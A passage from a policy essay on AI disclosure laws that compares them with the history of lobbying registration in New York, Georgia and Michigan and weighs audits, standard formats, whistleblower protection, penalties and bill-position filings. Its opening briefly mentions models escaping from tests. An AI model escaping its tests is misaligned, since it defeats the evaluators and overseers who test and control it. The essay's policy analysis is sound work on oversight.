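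### First step or substitute

The best argument for these laws, despite their gaps, is that later rules can build on them. Legislators who wanted to limit how often models escape from tests would first need to know how often it happens. A disclosure law also gives some office the job of reading the reports and gives legislators a text to amend after something goes wrong. Simpson observes that the political will to regulate AI in other ways seems to be weakening, so the realistic alternative to disclosure may be no regulation. But a legislature might pass a disclosure law, announce that it has dealt with the problem, and do nothing more.

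Strickland's histories of lobbying law in three states provide a long-run test. Registration came first in all three, and the table shows how long other measures took.

| State | First registration law | Agency with a clear duty to enforce | Limits on gifts to legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1906 | 1977 | 2007 |
| Georgia | 1911 | 1992 | 2013 |
| Michigan | 1947 | 1984 | 1984 |

The gift dates refer to the limits Strickland describes, and Michigan's is the year its 1978 law finally took effect. By these dates, gift limits came 37 years after registration in Michigan and about a century after it in the other two states.

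For much of that time, the early laws did very little. New York passed its law after investigators found that life insurers had made large political contributions with policyholders' money, but the law made no agency responsible for enforcing it. In 1931 more than a third of the state's registered lobbyists filed their expense reports late or not at all. Michigan's first law didn't require expense reports. Georgia's attorney general said in 1947 that he doubted one lobbyist in a thousand had ever registered.

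Stronger rules followed new scandals and new campaigners. Watergate helped bring about reform in New York, two citizens' groups pressed for Michigan's 1978 law, and Georgia's secretary of state campaigned alongside Atlanta newspapers for the 1992 reform. The filings themselves seldom exposed the problem. They came closest in New York, where Mario Cuomo cracked down on poor filings in 1975 and kept demanding a better law until the legislature passed one in 1977. That law created a commission that could subpoena witnesses. A weak disclosure law may therefore be most useful as a first step when it gives a determined official something to enforce.

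These histories can't show whether gift limits would have come sooner without the registration laws. Disclosure doesn't always come first. The insurance scandal that led to New York's registration law also encouraged Congress, and then the state, to ban corporate campaign contributions.

Lobbying laws restrict legislators' own relationships, which gives legislators a personal reason to prefer the mildest version, whereas AI laws restrict companies. The California and New York legislatures both voted to stop developers from releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but their governors vetoed the restriction or had it removed. Those votes give some reason to expect a shorter wait than Georgia's, although super PACs can also give legislators a personal reason to hesitate over AI laws.

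Strickland suspects that legislators kept even unpopular lobbying laws because they feared a backlash. State AI laws, however, face a threat from Congress. A federal law that required modest disclosures and barred states from requiring more would be a full substitute for stronger state rules, since states could not add to it after the next incident.

### What could be added

Six additions might repair particular steps. The evidence for them is uneven, and most of it comes from outside AI.

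| Addition | What it would repair | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random independent audits | Completeness of reports | Fairly good that audits find errors |
| Regulators' access to unredacted material | Completeness, and who reads the evidence | Suggestive, from one company |
| Standard formats | Who can use the reports | Moderate, from consumer products |
| Whistleblower protection | Completeness | Mainly a plausible argument |
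| Penalties for false statements | Completeness | Moderate, if someone enforces them |
| Public positions on AI bills | Completeness of lobbying reports | Weak |

The FEC's random audits of House campaigns in the 1970s and random sampling of food labels both found many errors, and both programmes then ended. Random audits of AI developers would therefore need funding that the companies' allies could not easily withdraw.

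With so few developers, an auditor could randomly select individual claims to check instead of companies. If a developer makes 20 safety claims about a model and one is false, an auditor who checks three has a 15 percent chance of picking it. If five are false, the chance of catching at least one rises to 60 percent. Random audits are better at discouraging habitual dishonesty than at finding a single lie, so a regulator should check the most important claims every time.

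Some claims would need constant records as well as occasional checks. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and publish how much of it goes towards making models more capable. They think companies could cheat the basic version too easily, but that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. Nobody has yet shown that this design works at a real company. Either kind of audit would also need scarce experts and give outsiders access to valuable secrets.

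METR's reviews are the best evidence for giving outsiders access to unredacted material, though they cover only Anthropic. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to its internal risk teams'. A voluntary arrangement is a useful trial, but the company can end it. A law could give regulators the same access permanently, but thieves might then steal secrets from the regulators too.

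The First Amendment objection is fairly weak, because test results don't reveal anyone's political associations. Still, the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling on charities' donor lists suggests that a regulator collecting confidential safety records should be able to show that it uses them.

**Standard formats** would be the easiest addition. The European Commission published a template for training-data summaries in 2025, whereas California's AB 2013 lets each developer choose the format. Shen and colleagues note that California also let companies choose the format of their privacy disclosures, which critics called "functionally useless". A common form would let a reader compare two developers in minutes, which fits Fung, Graham and Weil's finding that disclosure works best when people can compare the facts.

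A form might also be easier to defend in court. At the Ninth Circuit hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, and a fixed list of questions would set a clearer limit than 12 open-ended topics. But a form goes out of date quickly in a field that changes every few months, and companies learn to give the least informative answer that fits each box.

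**Whistleblower protection.** An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a report left out a failed test. SB 53 protects mainly staff who work on critical safety risks, so extending the same protection to every engineer would be a natural change. Shen and colleagues similarly argue that complaints from data workers and suppliers may be the only way to discover a false statement about training data. But the research on lobbying and campaign finance offers little evidence on how often such protection produces useful reports. Employees could reveal trade secrets or make mistaken accusations, which is a reason to protect confidential reports to a regulator before protecting disclosures to the press.

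**Penalties for false statements.** Enforcement seems to matter more than the size of the maximum fine. New York collected only $8,100 in penalties in 1975, yet filings jumped that year, whereas the Lobbying Disclosure Act's much larger fines went unused in 2025. Competitors can also challenge false statements. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), the Supreme Court let a juice company sue a competitor over a label it considered misleading. Rival AI developers have the expertise to spot a doubtful claim and a commercial reason to challenge it.

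Heavier penalties could also make companies say less, so they work only alongside a list of facts that companies must report. A company would have little basis for claiming a right to lie about whether it had run a test, but it could fairly object to a fine for a sincere prediction about risk that turned out to be wrong.

**Public positions on AI bills.** This is the only one of the six that would expose influence directly. Lobbying reports don't show whether a company wanted a provision in or out, but Anthropic's letter about SB 1047 did. If every large developer had to file such requests within a few days of making them, rival groups would have a chance to respond before the vote. Some Irish groups already use Ireland's lobbying register this way.

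No study has tested this for AI bills, and companies could get around it by leaving unpopular requests to a trade association. To prevent that, trade associations would also have to file and name the members that paid for the work.

It also raises the most serious constitutional objection, since lobbying is a form of petitioning the government. More than 100 interest groups in Michigan, calling themselves the Committee to Protect the First Amendment Right to Lobby, sued to stop the 1978 law. A judge agreed with them in 1981, but an appeals court reversed the decision within a year and most of the law survived. In Georgia, a federal judge struck down a $200 registration fee in 1995 after labour unions challenged it. A short form that costs nothing to file would probably be easier to defend.
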